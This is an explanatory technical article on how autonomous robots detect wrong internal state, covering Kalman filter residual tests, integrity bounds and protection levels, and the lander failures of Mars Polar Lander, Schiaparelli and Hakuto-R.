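# How an autonomous robot can detect that it is in an unsafe or unknown state, and what happens when its internal state is wrong

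## What unsafe, erroneous and indeterminate states are

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action in software and carries it out without a person steering it. Examples include delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, drones, driverless cars and planetary landers. Each acts on its internal state, a record of the world that includes estimates of its own position and speed, the mode it is in, the objects nearby and its progress on a task. Engineers have to distinguish being in danger from having a wrong internal state, because either can occur without the other.

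A hypothetical delivery robot is rolling down a sloping pavement towards a road crossing, where it should stop half a metre short of the kerb. It measures how far it has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels. On the wet paving, the wheels lock for a moment and the robot slides one metre without the count changing. From then on, the true state and the internal state differ by a metre, so when the software stops the robot "half a metre short of the kerb", it will be half a metre into the road.

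Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*, write this gap as e = x − x̂, the true position minus the estimated one. An experimenter with a surveyed reference can compute e afterwards, but the robot on the pavement can't because it doesn't know x. Most of the difficulty in detecting a wrong internal state comes from not knowing the true one.

### Fault, error and failure

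*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for such mishaps. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, since somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes. On the pavement, the slide is the fault, the robot's position estimate, which is wrong by a metre, is the error, and the failure occurs when the robot rolls past the kerb.

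An external fault can cause an error only where the system already contains a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. Wet paving causes an error in this robot because the designer equated wheel turns with distance. It would hardly affect a robot that measured its position against lamp posts. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, so the designer's assumption could lie dormant through a dry summer.

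An error is detected if a message or signal indicates it, and latent otherwise. The wheel count looks normal, so the missing metre stays latent. Many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy, sometimes unplanned, may catch them, or the system may never use the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time. If the robot had slid in the middle of an empty square and a satellite fix had corrected its position ten seconds later, no one would have noticed, and its developers would have missed a chance to learn that it slides.

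Errors can also spread from one component to another. When the position estimator passes a wrong position to the route planner, that is a failure of the estimator and a fault in the planner's input. Two accounts of one accident can therefore label the same event differently and both be correct.

A system can reach such a state without a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as the example. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the sequence of events is a reconstruction. The legs unfolded as planned and shook. The footpad sensors, working within their specification, sent a momentary signal to the computer, which shut down the descent engines as specified. The lander then hit the surface at about 80 km/h. In the vocabulary above, the fault was in the specification, and the error was a single entry in the internal state, which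 recorded that the lander was on the ground.

### Safe, unsafe and impossible to tell

A definition of "unsafe" should not depend on what any software has concluded. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A chemical plant that releases toxic material is therefore in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the material away from the town and no loss follows. The handbook also advises analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because it does not specify which condition to prevent. For the delivery robot, the description might be "the robot is in the carriageway outside a permitted crossing time". A robot half a metre into the road at four in the morning meets this description even if no car is in sight.

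The table compares the robot's actual situation with the software's assessment of it. An additional column covers the indeterminate state, in which the available evidence is not enough to tell whether the robot is safe.

| | Verdict: safe | Verdict: unsafe | Evidence does not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot is safe** | Correct. It rolls along the pavement and its recorded position is right. | False alarm. A drifting plastic bag registers as a collision about to happen. | Tall buildings block the satellite signals. The robot happens to be in the middle of the pavement. |
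| **Robot is unsafe** | Miss. It stands in the road, and its recorded position is on the pavement. | Correct. A wheel has jammed on a tram track, and the software has the position right and calls for help. | Tall buildings block the satellite signals. The robot happens to be at the edge of the kerb. |

The monitor is the component that observes the robot and determines whether it is safe. A miss is a dangerous condition that the monitor does not report, and a false alarm is a report it makes when nothing is wrong.

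The robot on the tram track is in serious danger even though its internal state is correct, so better sensors would not help it. The robot that slid in the empty square is safe, but its internal state is erroneous. Yan and colleagues describe a subtler error of this kind, in which the position happens to be nearly right but the software reports too small an uncertainty because it has ignored a dependence between two sensors. This has caused no harm yet, but the reported uncertainty will still be too small when the position error is large.

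Aviation has long used numbers to handle the cases in the right-hand column. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's reference work on satellite navigation, describes the method. The alert limit is the largest position error that the task can tolerate. The protection level is a computed bound that the true error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. A delivery robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a 2 m pavement has 0.7 m to spare on each side, so its alert limit is 0.7 m. With a protection level of 0.3 m, it may drive. If buildings block the satellites and the protection level grows to 0.9 m, the robot must stop using its position estimate, even if the true error at that moment is 0.1 m, because it cannot confirm that the error is that small.

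The same two numbers also distinguish types of error. If the protection level is 0.3 m, the system counts as available. A true error of 0.5 m is then what Navipedia calls misleading information, because the error exceeds the protection level, although the robot is still on the pavement. A true error of 0.8 m is hazardously misleading information, which is a miss. Such events must be far rarer than ordinary accuracy figures allow. Civil aviation tends to state accuracy for 95 per cent of errors, while integrity requirements range from 99.999 to 99.9999999 per cent.

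Ground positioning has since adopted the scheme too. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, the mobile-network standards body 3GPP adopted an integrity framework for cellular positioning in its Release 18. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a proposal for following vehicles through road tunnels, divides the doubtful region into two states. Operation is "degraded" when the bound exceeds the alert limit or the sensors can observe too little, and it drops to "fallback" when the vehicle's identity, the timing or the bound itself is invalid. The split is sensible because comparing an invalid bound with a limit yields no information. According to the paper, its own bound remains a candidate until trials show how often the true error stays inside it.

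### Software that judges its own safety

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot adds a safety rule that makes it brake at once if its distance to the kerb falls below half a metre. The only available estimate of that distance comes from the wheel count, and after the slide it is a metre too large. When the robot is at the very edge of the kerb, the estimate is 1.0 m, so the robot does not brake. Running the rule a thousand times a second or mathematically proving its code correct would not help, because the rule compares one entry in the internal state with another and never uses the robot's true position.

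The uncertainty attached to a position estimate can be wrong for the same reason as the position itself. If the estimator reports an uncertainty of five centimetres, it has calculated that figure from a model that assumes the wheels hardly slip. According to Yan and colleagues, such models usually go wrong because they understate a variance, omit a correlation between sources of error, leave out a kind of fault, or make a poor assumption about rare large errors. In each case the software can do the safety calculation correctly and still produce a result with little bearing on the real operation. They therefore distinguish credibility, which is whether the evidence justifies the reported uncertainty, from integrity, which is whether the risk of dangerous use without a timely warning stays below the limit for the task. A reported uncertainty of three metres is credible if the evidence supports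 it, but it is too large for driving along a pavement.

A robot's internal state can be wrong about more than its position. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of a controller that has a car recorded as in Park when it is in Reverse. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a robot instructed to find and wash a cup, whose gripper closes without securing it. A closed gripper does not confirm that the robot is holding the cup, and software that records "cup grasped" because it sent the command to close has not checked whether the grasp succeeded. A camera may then show that the cup is still on the table, but this does not establish why the grasp failed. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grip unsuitable or the motion late.

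A robot can detect errors in its internal state by checking it against evidence from a separate source. Navipedia reports that engineers commonly add a checking mechanism to navigation systems that is completely independent of the parts it checks. A cheaper measure is the residual test, which compares each sensor reading with the value the estimator predicted. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck et al., 2021) recommends that a robot also watch its surroundings for signs that a stored map no longer matches them, and then update the map or alert a person.

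How well a robot can detect errors by comparing two measurements depends on how independent the measurements are. If the wheels slip, two wheel counters can agree to the millimetre and both give the wrong distance. Avižienis and colleagues warn that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detecting mechanism cannot tell apart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on assuring robots that run on learned software, lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that supposedly redundant components may share.

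### Misses, false alarms and the time available

A checker with its own evidence still needs a threshold for how much disagreement to tolerate. A tighter threshold catches smaller errors but raises more false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can halt the robot often. A check that runs ten times a second makes 288,000 comparisons in an eight-hour shift. If one comparison in ten thousand raises a false alarm, the robot halts about 29 times a day, and its operator will soon want a looser threshold. The robot also halts when it lacks evidence. These halts are correct under the alert-limit rule, but a customer waiting for a parcel can't tell them from false alarms.

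One common remedy is to wait for several bad readings in a row before raising the alarm, and that spends time. The functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines a "fault tolerant time interval", which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. As *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains, the whole response has to fit inside it:

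detection time + reaction time < time until harm

The reaction ends only when the system reaches its safe state. For a robot, this is a minimal risk condition, which means a stable condition with acceptable remaining risk. A robot that is standing still is not always in such a condition.

Suppose the delivery robot is 1.5 m from the kerb and still rolling at 1.5 m/s when the slide ends. At that speed, it will reach the kerb in one second. An independent check runs every 0.1 s and raises the alarm after three bad readings, so detection takes 0.3 s. The brakes need 0.1 s to engage and, at a deceleration of 3 m/s², another 0.5 s to stop the robot. The full response takes 0.9 s, with 0.1 s to spare. If the operator raises the threshold to ten bad readings to reduce false alarms, detection takes 1.0 s and the full response takes 1.6 s. The alarm then sounds as the robot reaches the kerb, so the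 robot enters the road even though the check detected the fault. Yan and colleagues account for this in their definition of a hazardous event, which treats a warning after the permitted delay as no warning.

In practice, the right-hand side of the condition is imprecise. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers can record definitively when a fault began, but they rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. The left-hand side involves a trade-off. Spreading a function over many components adds delay at each step, while gathering it into one central computer saves time but, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, creates a single point of failure.

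These states are easier to identify in a fixed machine. A press in a cage repeats a few motions, its designer can list the ways it might hurt someone, and a person stands at the controls. Robots are often given autonomy because their surroundings are partly unknown, so nobody can list every dangerous situation, and Luckcuck and colleagues expect physical testing to struggle to be exhaustive. Some of the robot's components have learned their behaviour from data, and engineers cannot tell what they will do by inspecting them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an early mistake in a long task may become apparent only after the robot has touched something. There is also no driver on board to feel the wheels slide. Testing before deployment still finds many faults. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a field trial of one robot in which 33 bugs appeared, and a crude simulation could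 reproduce all but one of them. However, the field trial had already exposed those bugs, and a simulation cannot test a situation that nobody thought to include.

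## How a robot's estimate of its state goes wrong, and how it is checked

Few robots carry a sensor that gives their true position. Most carry several sensors that each measure something related to it, with errors, and a program called the state estimator combines the readings into one best guess. In each cycle, the estimator predicts where the robot should be, takes a sensor reading, compares the two, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, and it is often the easiest evidence to get that something has gone wrong.

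### One cycle of a state estimator

The standard estimator is the Kalman filter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) derives it for any number of quantities at once, but for a single quantity it needs only school arithmetic. Suppose the delivery robot now has a precise satellite receiver as well as its wheel counter, drives along a straight pavement at 1.5 m/s, and runs one cycle per second.

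| Step | Formula | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the position | x̄ = x̂ + u | 10.00 + 1.50 = 11.50 m |
| Predict its variance | P̄ = P + Q | 0.022 + 0.018 = 0.040 m² |
| Compute the residual | r = z − x̄ | 11.80 − 11.50 = 0.30 m |
| Compute the variance expected of the residual | S = P̄ + R | 0.040 + 0.050 = 0.090 m² |
| Compute the gain | K = P̄ / S | 0.040 / 0.090 = 0.44 |
| Correct the position | x̂ = x̄ + K r | 11.50 + 0.44 × 0.30 = 11.63 m |
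| Correct the variance | P = (1 − K) P̄ | 0.56 × 0.040 = 0.022 m² |

Here x̂ is the estimated position and P is its variance, the square of its typical error. A bar marks a value the filter has predicted but not yet corrected. The wheels measure a movement u since the last cycle, which adds variance Q. The satellite reading is z, with variance R. The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. A noisy sensor makes R large and K small, so the estimate stays close to the prediction.

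The variance is 0.022 m² at both the start and the end of the cycle, so the gain will be 0.44 in the next cycle too. The formulas for P, S and K do not include z. The filter computes its uncertainty from Q and R, which an engineer chose in advance, so it would report a typical error of 15 cm even if the readings came from a receiver on a different robot.

If the motion and the sensors are linear, and their errors are independent and bell-shaped with variances Q and R, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. Turning and measuring angles are not linear, so most robots use an extended version that replaces each curve with a straight line at the current estimate. Gammelli and colleagues warn that this version can diverge when the estimate is far from the truth, because the straight line then has the wrong slope. A Kalman filter also holds only one best guess, so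 a robot that could be in either of two similar rooms needs another method, such as a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and weights each by how well it fits the readings.

### How errors enter

Wheel slip makes the prediction wrong. In the slide described earlier, the robot moved a metre while the wheel count stayed the same. Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026), in *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, list slip as one reason a position computed from wheel counts alone is reliable over short distances but drifts over long ones.

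A saturated sensor has reached the limit of what it can measure. If a gyroscope can report at most 250 degrees per second, and a passer-by knocks the robot into a spin of 400 degrees per second for a fifth of a second, the recorded heading will be wrong by 30 degrees. The European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016 after an error of this kind. A stale reading describes an earlier moment accurately. If the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, a satellite position that takes 0.4 s to reach the filter places the robot 0.6 m behind its actual position.

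Satellite signals can give a robot the wrong position. A signal that bounces off a building travels further than a direct one, so the receiver overestimates its distance to the satellite. An attacker can also broadcast imitation signals to control the position the receiver computes.

Sometimes a sensor reading is correct but the filter matches it to the wrong object. Suppose identical bollards stand 1.5 m apart and the robot's position estimate is 0.8 m too far forward. When the robot detects a bollard, its software places that bollard 0.8 m past its true position on the map, only 0.7 m short of the next one. The software matches the reading to the next bollard because it is nearer, and this moves the estimate even further forward. Over the next few cycles the error settles at 1.5 m, where every bollard the robot detects fits the map.

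A memory error can also corrupt the robot's state without any sensor fault. If the robot stores its position as a whole number of centimetres, one flipped bit can shift it by 10.24 m. Bad values like this seldom stop the program. In *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, Katz, Hutchison and colleagues put exceptional values such as −1 into recorded messages and replayed them to a simulated Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot. Watching for crashes caught only 6 per cent of the runs in which the robot broke a safety rule. Their best tool, which looked for unusual patterns in counts of machine instructions and memory accesses, caught half of those runs, but a quarter of its detections were false. The tool did not record what the data contained, so a robot that exceeded its speed limit could look normal.

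### A wrong flag on Mars Polar Lander

Some of a robot's internal state is stored as flags, which are yes-or-no values such as "the lander has touched down". A flag has no variance, and no filter continually corrects it, so a wrong flag stays wrong until code changes it.

In the Mars Polar Lander accident of December 1999, described in the previous section, leg sensors sent a false signal and the computer shut down the engines while the lander was still above the ground. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed, explains how the computer detected touchdown. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the computer read 100 times a second. Two "on" readings in a row set that leg's touchdown flag. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over, which left little time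 to confirm the signal.

The legs sprang open at about 1,500 m, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In ground tests the jolt typically held a sensor on for between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any pulse of 20 milliseconds or more is certain to produce two "on" readings in a row. When the pulse ended, the sensor correctly returned to "off", but its touchdown flag stayed at "yes" because no code reset it. About a minute later the radar measured an altitude of 40 m, and from then on the software could act on the flags. It first ran a health check that rejected any sensor reading "on" at that moment. The sensor read "off" and passed. Because the flag was still set, the computer cut the engines while the lander was falling at about 13 m/s.

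The health check examined the sensor's current reading, but the shutdown decision used a value stored a minute earlier. The internal state was also inconsistent, because the radar altitude was 40 m while the flag recorded contact with the ground. A rule comparing the two would have exposed the error.

Engineers had several chances to find the flaw. The system requirements forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but the team left that rule out of the software requirements. A leg deployment test in June 1998 ran with the flight software on, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching it. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. Another test held one sensor permanently on, and the software correctly rejected it, which reassured the team. An engineer testing the next lander found the flaw after pressing the touchdown button too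 early, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down anyway. The fix was one line of code that clears the flag at every reading.

The board found "little doubt" about the probable cause, despite the missing descent data. Its best evidence came from two tests in which the next lander's legs were deployed in a cold vacuum chamber. In each test, at least one leg produced a pulse of 25 milliseconds or more, which was long enough to stop the engines. The tests show that the fault would very likely have destroyed the lander if it had survived until then, but not that it survived that long. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other failures that the board considered plausible, including a landing site that the craft could not survive.

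### Testing the residual

For numerical quantities such as position, the filter already computes everything needed for a check. Divide the squared residual by the variance expected of it:

d = r² / S

*Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) gives the general form for several readings at once, usually called the normalised innovation squared. If the filter's model is right, the residual varies around zero with variance S, and d follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. In that case d exceeds 6.63 one time in a hundred, so an engineer willing to accept one false alarm per hundred readings sets the threshold there.

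Suppose the robot slides a metre again, and ordinary noise brings the residual to 1.2 m. The estimate has a variance of 0.04 m² and the sensor 0.05 m², so S is 0.09 m² and

d = 1.2² / 0.09 = 1.44 / 0.09 = 16

This is far above 6.63, so the test raises an alarm. If the model were correct, a value that large would occur about six times in 100,000 readings.

The threshold of 6.63 corresponds to a residual of 0.77 m, so smaller errors can pass. The stale reading that placed the robot 0.6 m too far back passes with a score of 4. The mismatched bollard also passes, with a residual of 0.7 m and a score of 5.4. The correct match would have raised the alarm, with a residual of 0.8 m and a score of 7.1. Designers often choose an even looser threshold, because one false alarm every hundred seconds is too many. The satellite-positioning monitor in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*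 (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects a reading only when its residual exceeds five standard deviations, which corresponds to a score of 25. The one-metre slide would pass at that threshold.

When an alarm goes off, either the prediction or the reading could be wrong. Many filters treat the reading as wrong and discard it, which is known as gating. But after a slide, the error is in the prediction, so gating discards the reading the filter needs to correct it.

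Gating also distorts the average of d over many cycles, which engineers expect to be near one. A higher average suggests a bias or an overconfident filter, meaning one whose reported variance is too small, and a lower average suggests an overcautious one. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this interpretation fails when the average includes only the readings that passed the gate. With the 1 per cent threshold above, the surviving scores of a perfect filter average about 0.92, so an average of one would be a sign of mild overconfidence rather than of a healthy filter.

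### A drift too slow to notice

Now suppose the wheels count correctly and the satellite reading drifts forward by 0.02 m per cycle. Leave random noise aside for the moment. In the first cycle the residual is 0.020 m and the estimate moves by 0.44 of it. In the second and third cycles the residual is 0.031 m and 0.037 m. It then levels off, because each correction drags the estimate along behind the reading. The balance comes when the correction per cycle equals the drift per cycle:

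K r = 0.02, so r = 0.02 / 0.44 = 0.045 m

The score at that point is 0.045² / 0.09, or about 0.023, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the threshold. After 60 cycles, the reading is wrong by 1.20 m and the estimate by 1.17 m, but there is no alarm because the error grew gradually over a minute. If the reading had jumped by 1.2 m in one cycle, the score would have been 16, which is above the threshold.

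Random noise hardly changes this result. The residual now scatters around 0.045 m instead of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so about 1.1 per cent of readings exceed the threshold, compared with 1 per cent without drift. Averaging the signed residuals detects drift better because it cancels the noise but not the drift. However, the expected average takes about 290 cycles to become significant at the 1 per cent level, and by then the estimate is 5.8 m wrong. A designer could give the wheels more weight, which lowers the gain and enlarges the residual from drift, but the filter would then recover more slowly after a slide.

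### Errors that leave no trace in the residual

Better thresholds eventually help with a drift like this one, but not with an error that is consistent with the model. After the bollard mismatch has settled, the robot is 1.5 m from its estimated position, but its movements are measured correctly at the wheels and each bollard appears exactly where the map predicts. The residuals are therefore as small as they would be if the estimated position were correct.

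A related problem arises when a quantity is unobservable, meaning that it could change without changing any sensor reading. A robot in a long, smooth corridor can use a lidar, a laser scanner, to measure its distance from both walls, but it can't tell how far along the corridor it is because the scan looks the same ten metres further on. In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that computes a region that should contain the robot's true position. In a recording from a long corridor, the region contained the true position 0 per cent of the time when the software treated every direction as equally well measured. The full system detects the poorly measured direction and keeps the wider bounds predicted from motion sensors for that direction. Its region contained the true position throughout the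 recording.

The third blind spot is the filter's own variance, because the residual test uses only the sum S = P̄ + R. Suppose the true variances are 0.04 m² for the predicted position (P̄) and 0.05 m² for the sensor (R), but the filter uses 0.01 and 0.08. Both pairs add up to 0.09, so the residuals are the expected size, yet the filter reports a typical position error of 10 cm when the true figure is 20 cm.

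Testing P directly requires comparing it with the true error, which, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains, is possible only in simulation or with an outside reference system. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on public recordings with surveyed positions. For each of several common lidar estimators, they computed the region that should contain the true position 99.73 per cent of the time. On nine drone flights, the widely used FAST-LIO2 had the smallest average position error of all the systems, 8 cm, but its region never contained the true position. On ten recordings from a wheeled robot, its region contained the true position 0.05 per cent of the time. Changing the assumed sensor noise a thousandfold barely changed these figures. The same change improved another estimator, PALoc, from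 13 to 74 per cent on the wheeled robot, still well below the expected 99.73 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative that assumes each sensor error stays within a fixed limit, rather than following a bell curve, and computes every position compatible with those limits. The resulting region contained the true position in 100 per cent of cases, with an average error of 13 cm on the drone flights. The guarantee holds only while sensor errors stay within the limits, which the researchers took from manufacturers' specifications and separate calibration runs, with a margin. A large enough region will also easily contain the true position, so a user would want to know whether the region is small enough to navigate by. The failure of the conventional estimators is the firmer result, because it does not depend on accepting the new method.

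### When the robot is lost

If someone carries a robot to another room, its estimate of its position can be wrong by the length of the building. Roboticists call this the kidnapped robot problem. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling*, define it as finding the robot's position in a known map without an earlier estimate. This definition also covers a robot that has just been switched on or has lost track of its position on its own.

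The residual test easily detects a move of 40 m. Recovery is harder, particularly with gating. After the move, the delivery robot's filter would reject every satellite reading, and its variance would grow by 0.018 m² per cycle. A 40 m residual passes the threshold only when S reaches 1,600 / 6.63, or 241 m². That takes about 13,500 cycles, or nearly four hours, and the filter discards one correct reading per second until then. A filter without a gate starts correcting immediately but may take a long time to finish. In a simulation with radio positioning, *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) reports that a Kalman filter needed a prolonged period to converge after the robot was moved abruptly.

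Bilevich and colleagues tested recovery on a real robot, a small iRobot machine with a lidar. They carried it to ten places in each of three sites, with people nearby and some furniture moved, and compared their method with nav2-amcl, a common particle filter.

| Site | Approximate area | nav2-amcl recovered | New method recovered | Time for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20 m² | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | under 1 s |
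| Apartment | 70 m² | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.3 s on average |
| Office floor | 600 m² | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 15.7 s on average |

When nav2-amcl did recover, it took almost a minute on average, even though the experimenters requested a search of the whole map as soon as they put the robot down. The comparison therefore measures only recovery, and a robot that first had to detect that it had been moved would do no better.

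The new method searches the entire map in every cycle, so it needs no separate detector. It takes 16 distance readings, divides the space of possible positions and headings into boxes, and discards each box in which too few readings could match the walls. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats. Because people and moved chairs block some of the readings, the method requires only 70 or 80 per cent of them to match. The researchers based this share on weeks of lidar recordings, and they prove that the search does not discard the true position if the share is set correctly. A dense crowd could block too many readings, and they acknowledge that the robot may then lose its position for a while. The robot also cannot tell two identical rooms apart until it moves and sees something that differs.

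### Putting a bound on the error

A residual test checks for detectable errors. Integrity monitoring, introduced in the previous section, estimates how large an error could be without being detected. Hu and colleagues give a method for calculating this bound for a car that combines satellite signals with motion sensors.

The software first computes a position from all usable satellites. It then works out what the position would be without each single satellite, without each constellation (such as GPS or Galileo), and without each pair of these. If one satellite is faulty, the position without it will differ from the position with it. When any difference exceeds its threshold, the system withdraws the protection level for that second. Otherwise, in each direction, it looks for the smallest distance L that satisfies

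2 · tail((L − b₀) / σ₀) + Σ pₘ · tail((L − Tₘ − bₘ) / σₘ) ≤ risk budget

where tail(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds y. The first term covers the case without a fault, with σ₀ the standard deviation of the position and b₀ an allowance for small constant biases. The sum covers each possible fault m, which has probability pₘ. Tₘ is its detection threshold, and σₘ and bₘ describe the position without the suspect satellites. Because Tₘ is part of the formula, the bound already allows for a fault that sits just below the threshold. The total budget was one dangerous error in ten million evaluations.

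Hu and colleagues tested the method on two drives in Hong Kong, counting a position as usable when its protection level was below an alert limit of 15 m. On a 22 km route along fairly open roads, the system produced a valid protection level in 1,310 of 1,311 seconds, and the true horizontal error was always smaller. The position was usable 87.72 per cent of the time. The second drive ran for 4.5 km between tall buildings, where the receiver could use only a third of the satellites above the horizon mask. The error stayed below all 1,241 valid protection levels, even when it reached 56 m, but the position was usable only 20.83 per cent of the time, so a vehicle relying on this system would have had to use something else for the rest of the drive.

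The researchers also added artificial faults to the open-road recording. A sudden 60 m error in one satellite did not affect the position estimate, because an earlier check removed that satellite. A fault that grew by 2 m per second, like the drifting sensor above, reached only 73 per cent of its detection threshold, although another check withdrew the bound for one second. Whenever a bound was in force, it still exceeded the true error. When the researchers gave several GPS satellites different errors at once, the first alarm came after six seconds, in which the delivery robot would have travelled nine metres.

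These drives are only limited evidence for the method. They had no violations in 2,551 seconds, which shows at best that violations are rarer than about one in 850, far short of one in ten million. Even the one in 850 figure assumes that each second is an independent trial, but Hu and colleagues found that errors persist from one second to the next. They describe their results as consistency checks, not validation of the risk budget. The formula also considers at most two simultaneous fault events and covers larger numbers with a small remainder, but tall buildings can corrupt many signals at once.

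A pavement robot with an alert limit of 0.7 m could not use this system, because the typical horizontal error was 7.9 m even on the open roads. It would need cameras or lidar, with the same kind of bound on their position error. According to *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, its developers would have to measure how often that bound contains the true error, how often the system reports an unsafe position as safe, and how long it takes to raise an alert.

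## Finding which part is wrong when sensors and estimates disagree

When a residual test raises an alarm, either the prediction or the reading could be wrong. More generally, when two pieces of a robot's information conflict, the conflict alone does not show which one to reject.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish fault detection, which means finding that something has failed, from fault identification, which means finding what has failed. Many engineers call identification "fault isolation". Their example is a driverless car with two obstacle detectors, one using a laser scanner and the other a camera. If the two lists of obstacles differ, one of the detectors has failed or the comparison has raised a false alarm. If both detectors miss the same obstacle, the lists match and the comparison detects no fault.

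When sensors and estimates disagree, most software follows a rule its designers wrote in advance. Such rules led a Mars lander and a Moon lander to take opposite actions, and both crashed.

### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports an inquiry board's findings. The lander carried one inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation rate. The software added up the rotation over time to calculate the lander's attitude, the direction it pointed. A radar measured the distance to the ground.

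The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and made the lander swing back and forth about two and a half times a second. The rotation rate exceeded the IMU's range, so the IMU flagged its reading as saturated. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate. The real swings largely cancelled out, so the error in the calculated attitude grew for as long as the flag was set. The project team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the saturated output lasted about a second, and by then the calculated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees. At that rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees.

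The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally, within three degrees of the vertical. When the radar came on, its ranges were correct. To turn a range r into an altitude h, the software used the angle θ between the lander's axis and the vertical:

h = r cos θ

For a range of 3.7 km, the true and calculated altitudes were roughly

true: 3.7 × cos 0° = 3.7 × 1 = 3.7 km

calculated: 3.7 × cos 165° = 3.7 × (−0.966) = −3.6 km

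Every angle between 90 and 180 degrees has a negative cosine, so a much smaller attitude error would also have put the lander underground.

The software compared the radar's measurements with those from the IMU, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had planned only for a failed comparison caused by a radar fault. Because the lander could not land without its radar, their rule was to use the radar anyway once the time limit passed. The software did so and kept converting the ranges with the wrong attitude, which the procedure did not treat as a possible cause of the failure.

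The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then fired, and the rule for shutting them down used the lander's energy per kilogram:

E = g h + v² / 2

With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² and an estimated altitude of −3,600 m, the lander's potential energy term was about −13,300 joules per kilogram. A speed of 100 m/s would add only 5,000, so the total was far below the shutdown threshold. The thrusters stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the control logic allowed, instead of the planned 30 seconds reported in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground 34 seconds later at about 150 m/s.

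### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft inside the Moon's Atlas crater in April 2023. The lander estimated its altitude with an IMU and measured it with a laser rangefinder. According to SpaceNews, the two altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the crater rim. The ground drops about 3 km there, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

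ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes what followed. The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed, so the software classed the laser reading as faulty and blocked all the later ones. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km up. It was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s, exactly as planned for touchdown. It kept descending at that speed until it ran out of propellant, and then it fell. ispace does not explain why the final error was 5 km when the cliff was 3 km high. An altitude that rests on an IMU alone drifts, which may account for the rest.

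The engineers had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke. It suited the original landing site, a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the crater only a month before launch.

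| | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R Mission 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range sensor | Radar, working | Laser, working |
| What was wrong | Attitude, by about 165° | Expected height of the ground, by about 3 km |
| Rule for a conflict | Use the range sensor anyway | Reject the range sensor |
| Calculated altitude | Below ground | Zero |
| True altitude | About 3.7 km | About 5 km |

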